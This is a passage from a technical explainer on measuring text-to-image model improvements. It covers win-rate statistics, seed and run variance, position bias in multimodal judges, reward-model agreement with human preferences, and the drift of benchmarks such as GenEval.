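| Order of the images, for judges that compare them | The base model's image first instead of second | Only if the order is random |
| Repeated calls, for judges that sample their answers | The same question a second time | Yes |

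### How many prompts are enough

A win rate is a proportion, so its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons. For 70% on 500 prompts this is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives the range of 66% to 74% mentioned earlier. On 100 prompts the same win rate has an interval of about 61% to 79%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

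Small gains need large tests. Suppose a fine-tuned model would win 55% of all possible prompts. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780 comparisons

Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 190 prompts, and detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900. With 500 prompts, the developer would miss a true win rate of 55% about four times in ten.

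A model can also have a statistically significantly higher mean score than another while scoring higher on only about half the prompts. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) compared four generators on 1,000 captions. With one of the seeds, PixArt-Sigma had a significantly higher mean VQAScore than SDXL, 87.16 against 86.01, but it scored higher on only 49% of the prompts, and SDXL on 50%. PixArt-Sigma's mean was higher because it won by larger margins than SDXL did.

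### Same prompts, same seeds

Some prompts are hard for every generator. If each model had its own prompts, one might score higher just because its prompts were easier. Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of error. For the difference between two models' scores,

variance of the difference = variance A + variance B − 2 × r × (standard deviation A) × (standard deviation B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. It is zero if the prompts are unrelated. Take 500 prompts per model and a standard deviation of 10 points for each. With separate prompts, the 95% margin on the difference in means is ±1.2 points. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5 it is ±0.9, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is ±0.6. A gain of one point would be significant only with shared prompts.

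Using the same seeds for both models usually raises the correlation further, because related models often produce similar compositions from the same starting noise. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares each fine-tuned model with its base model this way, and *Images Talk Back* (2026) does the same for guidance methods.

Shared seeds can also change the win rate. Suppose the fine-tuned model's images score one point higher on average, and the differences follow a bell curve. If random noise gives the differences a standard deviation of 4 points, the model wins 60% of prompts. If shared seeds reduce that to 2 points, it wins 69% with the same average gain. Win rates with and without shared seeds are therefore not comparable.

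Developers sometimes make several images per prompt and count each one as a separate comparison. But a model that does well on a prompt with one seed tends to do well on it with others. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this tendency is:

intraclass correlation = variance between prompts ÷ (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

With m seeds per prompt, the correlation between comparisons on the same prompt multiplies the variance of the overall result by 1 + (m − 1) × (intraclass correlation). For 100 prompts with five seeds each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The 500 comparisons then give as much information as about 167 independent ones, and the interval around 70% runs from 63% to 77%. Adding more seeds to these 100 prompts could not raise the equivalent number of independent comparisons above 200.

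The correction can be large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI programming tools, used 36 tasks with 13 repeats each and found correction factors between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, the 468 results gave only about as much information as 38 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

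### Seeds, training runs and set-ups

Changing the seeds shifts an average over many prompts only slightly, but even a small shift matters when two models have similar scores. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) tested its method on three generators with ten seeds each. For the generator STAR, the method raised the mean score on DPG, a benchmark of detailed prompts, from 70.28 to 70.40. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.12 and 0.11. If the variation follows a bell curve and each version is run with one independent seed, STAR would score lower with the method than without it about 23% of the time.

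Zhang and Wan found that the CLIPScore and DSG rankings of their four generators changed across three seeds, and concluded that these scorers are less trustworthy. The CLIPScore reversal was between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is unsurprising because their averages over the three seeds differ by only 0.05. However, VQAScore puts the two models about ten points apart, so CLIPScore may be insensitive to a real difference. By contrast, *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, found stable rankings over five seeds.

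Results can vary between training runs by much more than the usual margin of error. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 16 times with each of several rewards, changing only the training seed. With the most successful reward from their main judge, the fine-tuned models beat the base model on an average of 66.4% of 1,200 prompts, as scored by HPSv2.1, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points between runs. For a single run, the usual formula based on the number of prompts gives a margin of ±2.7 points, but the spread between runs implies a margin of about ±10. The average gap between this reward and another was 1.1 points over the first three runs of each and 11.4 points over all 16.

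Three models trained on random rewards won only 42% of prompts on average, so training on a useless reward does not always produce a win rate of 50%.

The spread between runs matters when the claim is that the training method improves generators, because that claim also covers future runs and so needs evidence from several runs. A developer who releases one fine-tuned model needs to show only that this model is better. The spread may be smaller in larger-scale training, since these runs used 64 images per training step, compared with 1,152 in the public configuration of Flow-GRPO.

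Comparing scores from different papers can create an apparent gain because their set-ups differ. Chang and colleagues measured the base model's GenEval score as 67.0, while the published figure is 63. The 16 models behind the 66.4% win rate averaged 69.1. Compared with the published figure, that would look like a gain of 6 points, almost three times the 2.2 points they measured under matched conditions.

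Scores can also shift when an image changes in ways nobody can see. Zhang and Wan raised every pixel value by one on a scale from 0 to 255. This changed an image's CLIPScore by 0.74 on average, more than the 0.63 gap between the best and worst generators with the same seed. VQAScore changed by 0.44 on average and DSG by 3.09, and one image's DSG score changed by 50. Score shifts in random directions mostly cancel over 1,000 images. But if the developer saves or resizes the two models' images differently, the shifts might all be to one model's advantage.

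### Dividing up the variance

An intraclass correlation estimates one source of variation at a time. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for educational tests, estimates several at once and predicts how much each kind of repetition would improve reliability. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated ratings of 120 short texts. Three language models rate each text five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, for 7,200 ratings in total. The method would be the same for images.

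| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Consistent differences between texts | 1.089 |
| Models ranking the texts differently | 0.154 |
| Wordings ranking the texts differently | 0.052 |
| Particular combinations of model and wording | 0.072 |
| Repeated calls and remaining error | 0.108 |

The table leaves out differences in overall severity, which don't affect the ranking. The reliability of a single rating is the first variance divided by the total, 1.089 ÷ 1.475, or 0.74. An evaluator who only repeated the calls to one model with one wording would estimate it at 0.93, because every source except the last would stay fixed and be counted as real differences between texts. Averaging five calls to the same model with the same wording raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while averaging four calls spread over two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances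 to illustrate the calculation, so the figures do not describe any real judge.

The same reasoning helps a developer decide where to spend money. Using the spread that Chang and colleagues found, the standard error for a training method after one run scored on 1,200 prompts is roughly √(5.0² + 1.4²), or 5.2 points. Doubling the prompts reduces this only to about 5.1, while a second training run reduces it to about 3.8.

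### How repeatable multimodal judges are

CLIPScore and the learned reward models are fixed calculations, so they give the same image and prompt essentially the same score every time. Multimodal judges can change their answers, but repeating the same question usually makes little difference to an average. *DetailMaster* (2025), a benchmark of long prompts, rescored images from five generators using random sampling, and the results changed by less than 0.5%. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) found that taking a majority vote over nine calls raised the agreement of GPT and Gemini judges with people by about one percentage point but did not improve it for the Qwen3-VL judges.

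Individual choices can be less stable than averages. When Chang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same questions repeatedly, its choice of the best image changed at least once in 11 of 60 sets (18.3%).

The order of the images affects a judge's pick much more than repeating the same prompt does. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge 128 groups of eight images. Repeating the prompt never changed its pick, because they read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer. Reordering the images changed its pick in 62.5% of groups.

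They also tested five judges on 729 image pairs for which annotators had chosen the image that better matched a caption. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the annotators' choice 86.6% of the time when that image came first, but 45.1% of the time when it came second. Across the five judges, this gap ranged from 7 to 43 percentage points.

A bias this large could produce the invented developer's result by itself. Suppose people prefer each model's image on half of the prompts, and the fine-tuned model's image always appears first. On pairs like these, Qwen3-VL-8B would pick the first image 86.6% of the time when people prefer it and 54.9% of the time when they don't. The fine-tuned model would then win 71% of comparisons, even though people prefer its images only half the time.

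*When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested whether position bias came from labelling the images with letters. When meaningless two-character codes replaced the letters, a Qwen judge still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from an unbiased judge. Changing the order of the images changed its choice on 62.7% of 300 prompts.

Evaluators can largely remove the bias from a win rate by asking about every pair in both orders. Hu and colleagues count both answers. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps a winner if both answers agree or if one is a tie, and records a tie if the answers conflict. Chang and colleagues add up how strongly the judge favours each image in the two orders. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised agreement with annotators from 65.8%, with a single question in random order, to 70.1%. Random order also stops the bias from favouring one model, but it leaves more noise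 in each comparison.

Judges also respond to small changes in their instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors and line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms, then measured how much these edits changed the way seven judges used the rating scale. They treated a value below 0.1 as acceptable, but for judgments of images the values ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

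Replacing one judge with another is a stricter test. In *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini rated generated scientific figures for correctness, structure and use of the discipline's drawing conventions. Across 46 cases, the two judges' ratings correlated at 0.58 to 0.63 and matched exactly 43% to 54% of the time. With so few cases, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.37 to 0.76. Chen had not yet compared the ratings with those of human experts. Either judge might still be highly consistent with itself, since the correlations only measure agreement between the two.

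### Noise limits correlations

Random error in two sets of scores weakens the correlation between them. Psychometricians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

A true correlation can't be higher than 1, so the highest observed correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the average human rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the scorer has a reliability of 0.6, that maximum is √0.54, or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.82.

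Chen's result suggests a reliability of about 0.6 for one judge, if disagreement between judges counts as error. Averaging two such judges raises the reliability to 2 × 0.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 0.75 and the ceiling to 0.82.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the judge and the human raters make the same mistakes, their correlation can exceed the ceiling. It can also exceed the ceiling by chance when the sample is small.

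### Repeatable but wrong

CLIPScore is almost perfectly repeatable, but running it again would not show whether its scores match people's preferences. On 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators, Hu and colleagues found that it picked the image people preferred only 51.0% of the time, about the same as chance, even though the people agreed with one another on about 95% of these pairs. The test was harder than a random sample would be, because Hu and colleagues had removed pairs on which nearly all of their nine automated judges agreed.

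Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in multimodal judges that rated edited images and images generated under extra controls, such as a sketch. The judges' ratings had a reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, but their correlation with human ratings was close to zero. Attenuation can't explain so low a correlation, because even if the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, the ceiling on the correlation would be at least 0.63.

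Agreement between judges offers little more protection. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on office work, two judges' scores for visual material correlated at 0.87, but the main judge's correlation with human raters was −0.26. The correlation with human raters is based on 24 items, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.2, but even +0.2 is low.

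Kishore's simulation shows how a bias can make ratings look more reliable. Kishore simulated language models that favour longer texts. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating, close to the ceiling of 0.90. But for each standard deviation of extra length, the models' ratings rose by 0.23 points more than the human ratings did. Because every model favoured the same texts every time, the reliability calculation treated part of the bias as a consistent difference between texts.

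## Do scorers agree with people, and does the agreement last?

A scorer that guesses agrees with people on 50% of image pairs. Any other scorer's agreement rate depends partly on which pairs it judges. HPSv2, for example, agrees with people on 83% of the pairs in one set and 55% in another.

### Agreement on the reward models' own test sets

Each learned reward model comes with a dataset of human choices, and its developers set part of it aside for testing. Ma and colleagues ran several scorers on four of these test sets. HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2, and HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3.

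| Scorer | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | ImageReward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.1% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Reward models agree with people more on their own datasets than on others. PickScore beats ImageReward by 9.4 points on its own Pick-a-Pic pairs but trails it by 3.5 points on ImageReward's pairs. HPSv2's agreement drops 18 points from its own dataset to the next version, which adds high-quality photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev.

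Rates in different columns are hard to compare because people agree with one another more on some sets than on others. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and required 90% agreement. Pick-a-Pic records one user's choice for each pair. If 70% of people would choose the left image, the best a scorer can do is pick that image, which will match a randomly chosen user only 70% of the time. HPSv3's 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic may therefore be closer to the highest achievable rate than its 76.9% on HPDv3.

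The aesthetic predictor agrees with people on 76.8% of HPDv2 pairs, a higher rate than ImageReward's, even though it never receives the prompt. A high agreement rate on HPDv2 is therefore some evidence that a scorer tracks human preference, but hardly any evidence that it can detect whether an image follows its prompt.

Averaging over many prompts cancels much of a scorer's random error, so scorers can rank generators better than they judge single pairs of images. Ma and colleagues compared each scorer's ranking of generators with a human ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward, 0.76 for the aesthetic predictor and 0.30 for CLIP. These figures come from only about ten generators, so the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The generators ranged from Stable Diffusion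 2.0 to FLUX.1-dev, and telling those two apart is much easier than telling a base model from a fine-tuned copy. Even so, HPSv2 gave identical scores to three of the stronger generators.

### Agreement on images from newer generators

Multimodal RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues on which CLIPScore did no better than chance, has 1,000 image pairs from generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Many of its prompts require reasoning, complicated compositions or legible text. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested multimodal judges on this benchmark and HPDv3, so their results on the two can be compared.

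| Scorer | HPDv3 pairs | Multimodal RewardBench 2 pairs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6% | 51.0% | +2.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% | −4.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 54.7% | −10.6 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% | −7.0 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 57.6% | −9.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% | −1.5 |

Hu and colleagues report over 90% human agreement on their pairs. With 1,000 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so chance could explain the gap between PickScore and HPSv3, but not the one between HPSv3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

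Accuracy may have fallen partly because the newer pairs are harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely dropped, but Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open judge, lost almost as much as HPSv2. Much of HPSv3's drop is probably due to losing the advantage of being tested on its own dataset. That can't explain the drops for ImageReward and PickScore, which hadn't trained on HPDv3. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models become less accurate on images from generators more capable than those in their training data. But the prompts also changed, and a scorer built on CLIP may be unable to follow a prompt that requires reasoning, even when the images resemble its training data.

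Direct evidence suggests that preference scorers are weak at checking whether images match prompts. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave scorers one image with two captions, only one of them correct, so that the image's looks could not affect the choice. On two sets of questions about where objects were, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 chose the right caption between 48.9% and 53.5% of the time, while HPSv3 chose it 79.1% of the time on one set and 85.9% on the other.

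HPSv3 nevertheless averaged 12.9 points lower across the caption tests than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues identify as its starting point, although preference training had raised its agreement on ImageReward's pairs by 10.2 points. Ma and colleagues name an older release, Qwen2-VL, as the starting point, so some of the 12.9-point gap may be a difference between releases. But Su and colleagues also trained a smaller model on ImageReward's pairs themselves, and its visual understanding declined in the same way, even when they adjusted only a small part of the network. They attribute the decline to the form of the data. The two images in a preference pair usually differ in both looks and content, so a scorer can often pick the preferred image by its looks alone. Adding pairs with one image and two captions to the training data improved both abilities.

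Several papers from 2026 report results for newer judges on Hu and colleagues' pairs. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72.7% for Qwen3.5-397B, 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate is below the 70.5% that Hu and colleagues measured for the older GPT-5, but the two papers used different instructions, which may explain the whole difference. Three papers report agreement of 57.6%, 59.4% and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same pairs.

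Scorers agree with people more often when they use written criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* had judges explain why people preferred one image in labelled examples, kept the explanations that led back to the human choice, and merged them into a checklist. The checklist raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people from 75.1% to 78.9%. Kan and colleagues trained a much smaller model to write its own weighted criteria for each prompt before scoring the two images, which raised its agreement from 66.3% to 72.0%. Another response to ageing scorers is to keep collecting people's choices. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026.

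Judges also do worse when they rate images one at a time. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 59.4% of pairs when it saw both images together, but on only 26.5% when it rated each image alone. A rate so far below chance suggests that the judge often gave both images the same rating and that ties counted as misses. In *VIEScore2*, Du, Ku and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to rate single images. On held-out images, its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores, against 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose judge they tested. However, those images came from the same sources as its training data, which gave it an advantage like PickScore's on Pick-a-Pic pairs.

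### Which pairs a benchmark keeps

Hu and colleagues filtered their pairs twice, and the two filters push the agreement rates in opposite directions.

Before asking any people, the researchers showed each pair to nine multimodal judges in both orders, which gave 18 answers. They discarded a pair if at least 90% of the answers (17 of the 18) agreed. Removing these easy pairs lowers the rate at which judges agree with people. For example, if 40% of the original pairs are easy, and a judge matches people on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, it matches them on 77% of all the pairs but only 65% of those left once the easy ones are removed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine judges, so the filter removed pairs that these two found easy. None of the nine was a reward model, which if anything should have helped the reward models in the comparison.

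Three people then judged each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was near the middle of the scale, or if the majority vote was a tie. They kept about half of the annotated pairs. Dropping contested pairs raises a scorer's agreement with people, because a scorer can't reliably match people who disagree with each other. It also raises the agreement rate between annotators, reported as 95%, because Hu and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they had used to drop pairs. New annotators would probably agree less often.

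Kan and colleagues' work on GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 pairs, shows the size of this second effect. They asked three experts to relabel the pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. HPSv3's agreement with the labels rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, GPT-5.4's from 64.2% to 74.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%. Part of the rise came from removing pairs with wrong labels or mismatched images.

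In the same data, the ranking of scorers depends on the test. HPSv2, PickScore and HPSv3 all beat GPT-5.4 by 4 to 7 points on the original GenAI-Bench, but lost to it by 7 to 13 points on Hu and colleagues' pairs. An evaluator choosing a scorer by its agreement rate needs rates measured on images like the ones being evaluated.

The most relevant breakdown for fine-tuning is by the source of the two images in each pair. In 57.4% of Hu and colleagues' pairs, the same generator made both.

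| Judge | Both images from one generator | Images from different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

All five judges did worse on images from the same generator than on images from different ones, by up to 12 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to finer differences between the images. A base model and its fine-tuned version count as different generators, but with shared seeds their images can be as similar as two images from one generator. The judges' performance is probably closer to the left-hand column for a light fine-tune, and closer to the right-hand column for a heavy one that changes the style of every picture.

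### What agreement implies for a 70% win rate

Suppose people prefer the fine-tuned model's image on a share w of the prompts, and a scorer agrees with them at the same rate, a, whichever model's image they prefer. The scorer then picks the fine-tuned model's image when people prefer it and the scorer agrees, or when people prefer the base model's image and the scorer is wrong:

scorer's win rate = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

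If people prefer the fine-tuned model's output 60% of the time (w = 0.6) and the scorer agrees with people 60% of the time (a = 0.6), the scorer's win rate is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. Errors of this kind pull the result toward 50% without reversing it, which makes it harder to detect. By the earlier calculation, telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 prompts, while telling 60% from 50% takes about 190. A study using an unbiased scorer with 60% agreement would therefore need about 25 times as many prompts as one that asked people directly.

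At a = 0.6, the formula can't give a win rate above 60%, even if people prefer the fine-tuned model's image every time. The invented developer reported 70%, with an interval of 66% to 74%, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. If the developer's scorer was HPSv3, which has 60.2% agreement on recent images, either it agrees with people more often on the developer's pairs than on the benchmark's, or its errors favour the fine-tuned model.

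The innocent explanation is quite possible, because the benchmark leaves out easy pairs and the developer's 500 prompts presumably don't. And if the errors really are even, the truth is better than the developer claimed. Solving the formula for w gives

w = (scorer's win rate − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

If a scorer agrees with people 80% of the time, a win rate of 70% implies that people prefer the fine-tuned model on 83% of prompts. If it agrees with them 75% of the time, the same win rate implies 90%.

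Uneven errors lead to a very different conclusion. Let the scorer agree with people 80% of the time when they prefer the fine-tuned model's image, but only 40% of the time when they prefer the base model's. If people have no overall preference, so that w = 0.5, then

scorer's win rate = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

The overall agreement rate is again 60%, so the same published numbers, 60% agreement and a 70% win rate, could occur with no improvement.

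The agreement rate limits how far uneven errors can distort the win rate. Each pair on which the scorer and people disagree changes the win count by at most one, so the human win rate must lie within (1 − agreement rate) of the scorer's. If the scorer's win rate is 70% and it agrees with people on 75% of pairs, the human win rate is between 45% and 95%. At that 70% win rate, agreement on the developer's own pairs would have to exceed 80% to guarantee that people prefer the fine-tuned model on more than half of the prompts. None of the judges described above reached 80% on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, even with written criteria.

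Published win rates are often well above the maximum possible if scorers erred equally often on the pairs each model won and agreed with people at the rates measured on recent images. The win rates quoted earlier for Diffusion-DPO, for example, reached 73.3%. Those images came from SDXL, an older generator on which the scorers may agree with people more often, so the excess doesn't prove bias. But a reader can't rule out bias from the agreement rate alone. If people have judged some of the developer's pairs, the evaluator can calculate agreement separately for the pairs each model won. In the earlier example of uneven errors, the two rates would be 80% and 40%.

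### How GenEval drifted away from people

A prompt-consistency scorer can also come to agree less with people as generators change, and GenEval is the clearest documented example. It uses an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and uses CLIP to identify colours. When GenEval came out in 2023, its judgments matched people's on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

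Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They produced an image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and asked three people whether it matched the prompt. For six of the generators, they also produced images from longer versions of the prompts, to which a language model had added detail, and had people judge these images against the original prompts. They collected 23,226 annotations in total. These are the results for the original prompts, with the gaps as Kamath and colleagues calculated them before rounding.

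| Generator | GenEval's score | Share correct according to people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

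GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval also scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 3.4 points below Bagel, while people scored it 5.4 points above. The 17.7-point error is much larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval that papers often report as progress.

GenEval kept the same rules during this time as generators' pictures changed. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector can fail to recognise a table that a newer generator draws differently. The position rules may also reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects' boxes overlap so much. Two equally accurate generators can therefore get different scores, which means GenEval lacks measurement invariance across generators.

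This matters for fine-tuning because training can close the gap without improving the pictures. With the longer prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 82.1% on GenEval and 96.7% with people. If fine-tuning raised its GenEval score by 10 points, at most 3.3 of those points could be real improvement, because people had already accepted all but 3.3% of its images. The other 6.7 or more would come from images that were easier for the detector to recognise or that it wrongly accepted. Kamath and colleagues didn't compare any fine-tuned models with their base models, so how often this happens is unknown. But all four of the newest generators scored at least 94.8% with people on the longer prompts, which leaves little room for real gains on GenEval.

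### Soft-TIFA

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts built from templates. Kamath and colleagues count the "atoms" in each prompt, meaning its objects, attributes, numbers and relations. "Three pink pigs" has three, and the prompts range from three to ten. People judged that the best generator got every atom right on only 35.8% of prompts, so generators still have plenty of room to improve.

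Soft-TIFA scores the images by combining TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities. It asks one question per atom and averages the probabilities that the answering model gives to the correct answers, so the score reflects that model's uncertainty. Templates generate both the prompts and the questions, so every atom is checked. TIFA instead uses a language model to write its questions, which can miss parts of a long prompt.

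The average has two versions. Suppose an image shows two pink pigs instead of three, and the model gives probabilities of 0.20 to the correct number, 0.95 to the correct colour and 0.95 to the correct animal.

arithmetic mean = (0.20 + 0.95 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.70

geometric mean = (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.95)^(1/3) = 0.57

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of correct atoms. The geometric mean drops further when any atom is wrong, and Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the output matches the whole prompt.

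With Qwen3-VL answering the questions, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached an AUROC of 94.5%, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

A scorer with a high AUROC puts images in roughly the right order, but its score may not match the percentage of images that people judge correct. In the example, people would mark the prompt as failed, but the geometric mean is still 0.57. This makes the averages too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6% by the geometric mean and 31.0% according to people, and Qwen-Image scored 33.8% and 26.8%. Soft-TIFA put the two models in the right order but showed a lead of 10.8 points, compared with 4.2 in people's ratings. A developer who used this score to report the size of a gain could overstate it considerably.

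Kamath and colleagues also looked for drift by running VQAScore with three question-answering models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model agreed well with people about generators older than itself and progressively less well about newer ones. The decline did not start at the same generator for all three models, as it should have if later generators were simply harder to judge. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because a question about one object depends less on the picture's overall style, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it may still drift over a longer period. Their evidence also comes entirely from template prompts. When users write prompts freely, a person or a program still has to identify the atoms.

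### Whether agreement predicts better selection

People also use scorers for best-of-N selection, in which a generator makes N images for a prompt and the scorer picks one to keep. If scorers with higher agreement rates reliably pick better images, a benchmark of agreement rates measures something useful. Researchers disagree about whether those scorers do pick better images.

Hu and colleagues found that a multimodal judge's accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of the outputs it selected. They generated eight candidates per prompt from each of two generators and had seven judges choose between them in knockout tournaments, then did the same for image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. The correlation was above 0.8 in every case. Selection by GPT-5 raised FLUX's score on a benchmark of compositional prompts from 73% to 79%. With seven judges,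 however, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. They also measured quality with each task's usual metrics, which were automated for images.

Li, Fan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026). They built small scorers by adding a single trained layer to an unchanged vision-language model, then used them to pick the best of 16 image captions or answers to questions about images. A scorer's accuracy on reward benchmarks didn't predict how much it improved the selection. On one set of hard questions, the scorer with the lower benchmark accuracy picked the right answer more often, by 3.6 points. Two other scorers had almost the same benchmark accuracy, 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed by 6.4 points in how well they recognised captions with invented details.

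These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues compared general-purpose judges of very different ability, while Li and colleagues compared closely related scorers. A correlation that is clear over a wide range of accuracy can easily disappear over a narrow one. Li and colleagues also found that how much any scorer helped depended on the candidates. Taking the generator's most common answer beat their scorers when the generator was usually right, but every outside scorer beat that method when the generator was often confidently wrong. A fixed set of benchmark pairs can't show this dependence.

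Li and colleagues also ran one test on generated images, in which Qwen-Image made 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts and an object detector decided which were correct. Choosing an image at random gave a correct one 76.5% of the time. Choosing with CLIP, which is close to guessing on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, raised this by 3.0 points. A scorer trained on the generator's own successes and failures raised it by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 10.3. Li and colleagues trained two such scorers, and the better selector agreed less with people on Hu and colleagues' pairs. However, the same type of detector had labelled the training examples, so part of the gain may come from predicting the detector's output. Su and colleagues report a similar result for a reward model that predicted preferences about as well as existing ones but did much better on the caption tests. The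 images it selected passed GenEval more often, by 4.0 points on average.

These two image studies suggest that a developer who mainly cares about prompt consistency should choose a scorer by how well it spots the mistakes the generator actually makes, rather than by how well it agrees with general preferences. However, both studies used a detector, rather than people, to measure whether the chosen images were better.

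## Testing which features of prompt and image move the score

A scorer's agreement rate with people doesn't show which image features affected its choices. A controlled test can show this by changing one feature at a time. For example, an editor could start with an image that fits the prompt "a red cube on a blue table". If the editor changes only the cube's colour, to green, a prompt-consistency score should fall. If the editor changes only the wallpaper, which the prompt doesn't mention, the score should stay about the same.

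The test needs both halves, because a 5-point drop for the green cube means little if new wallpaper moves the score just as much. It also needs many images. When Zhang and Wan raised every pixel value by one, one image's VQAScore moved by more than 10 points, although the average shift was under half a point.

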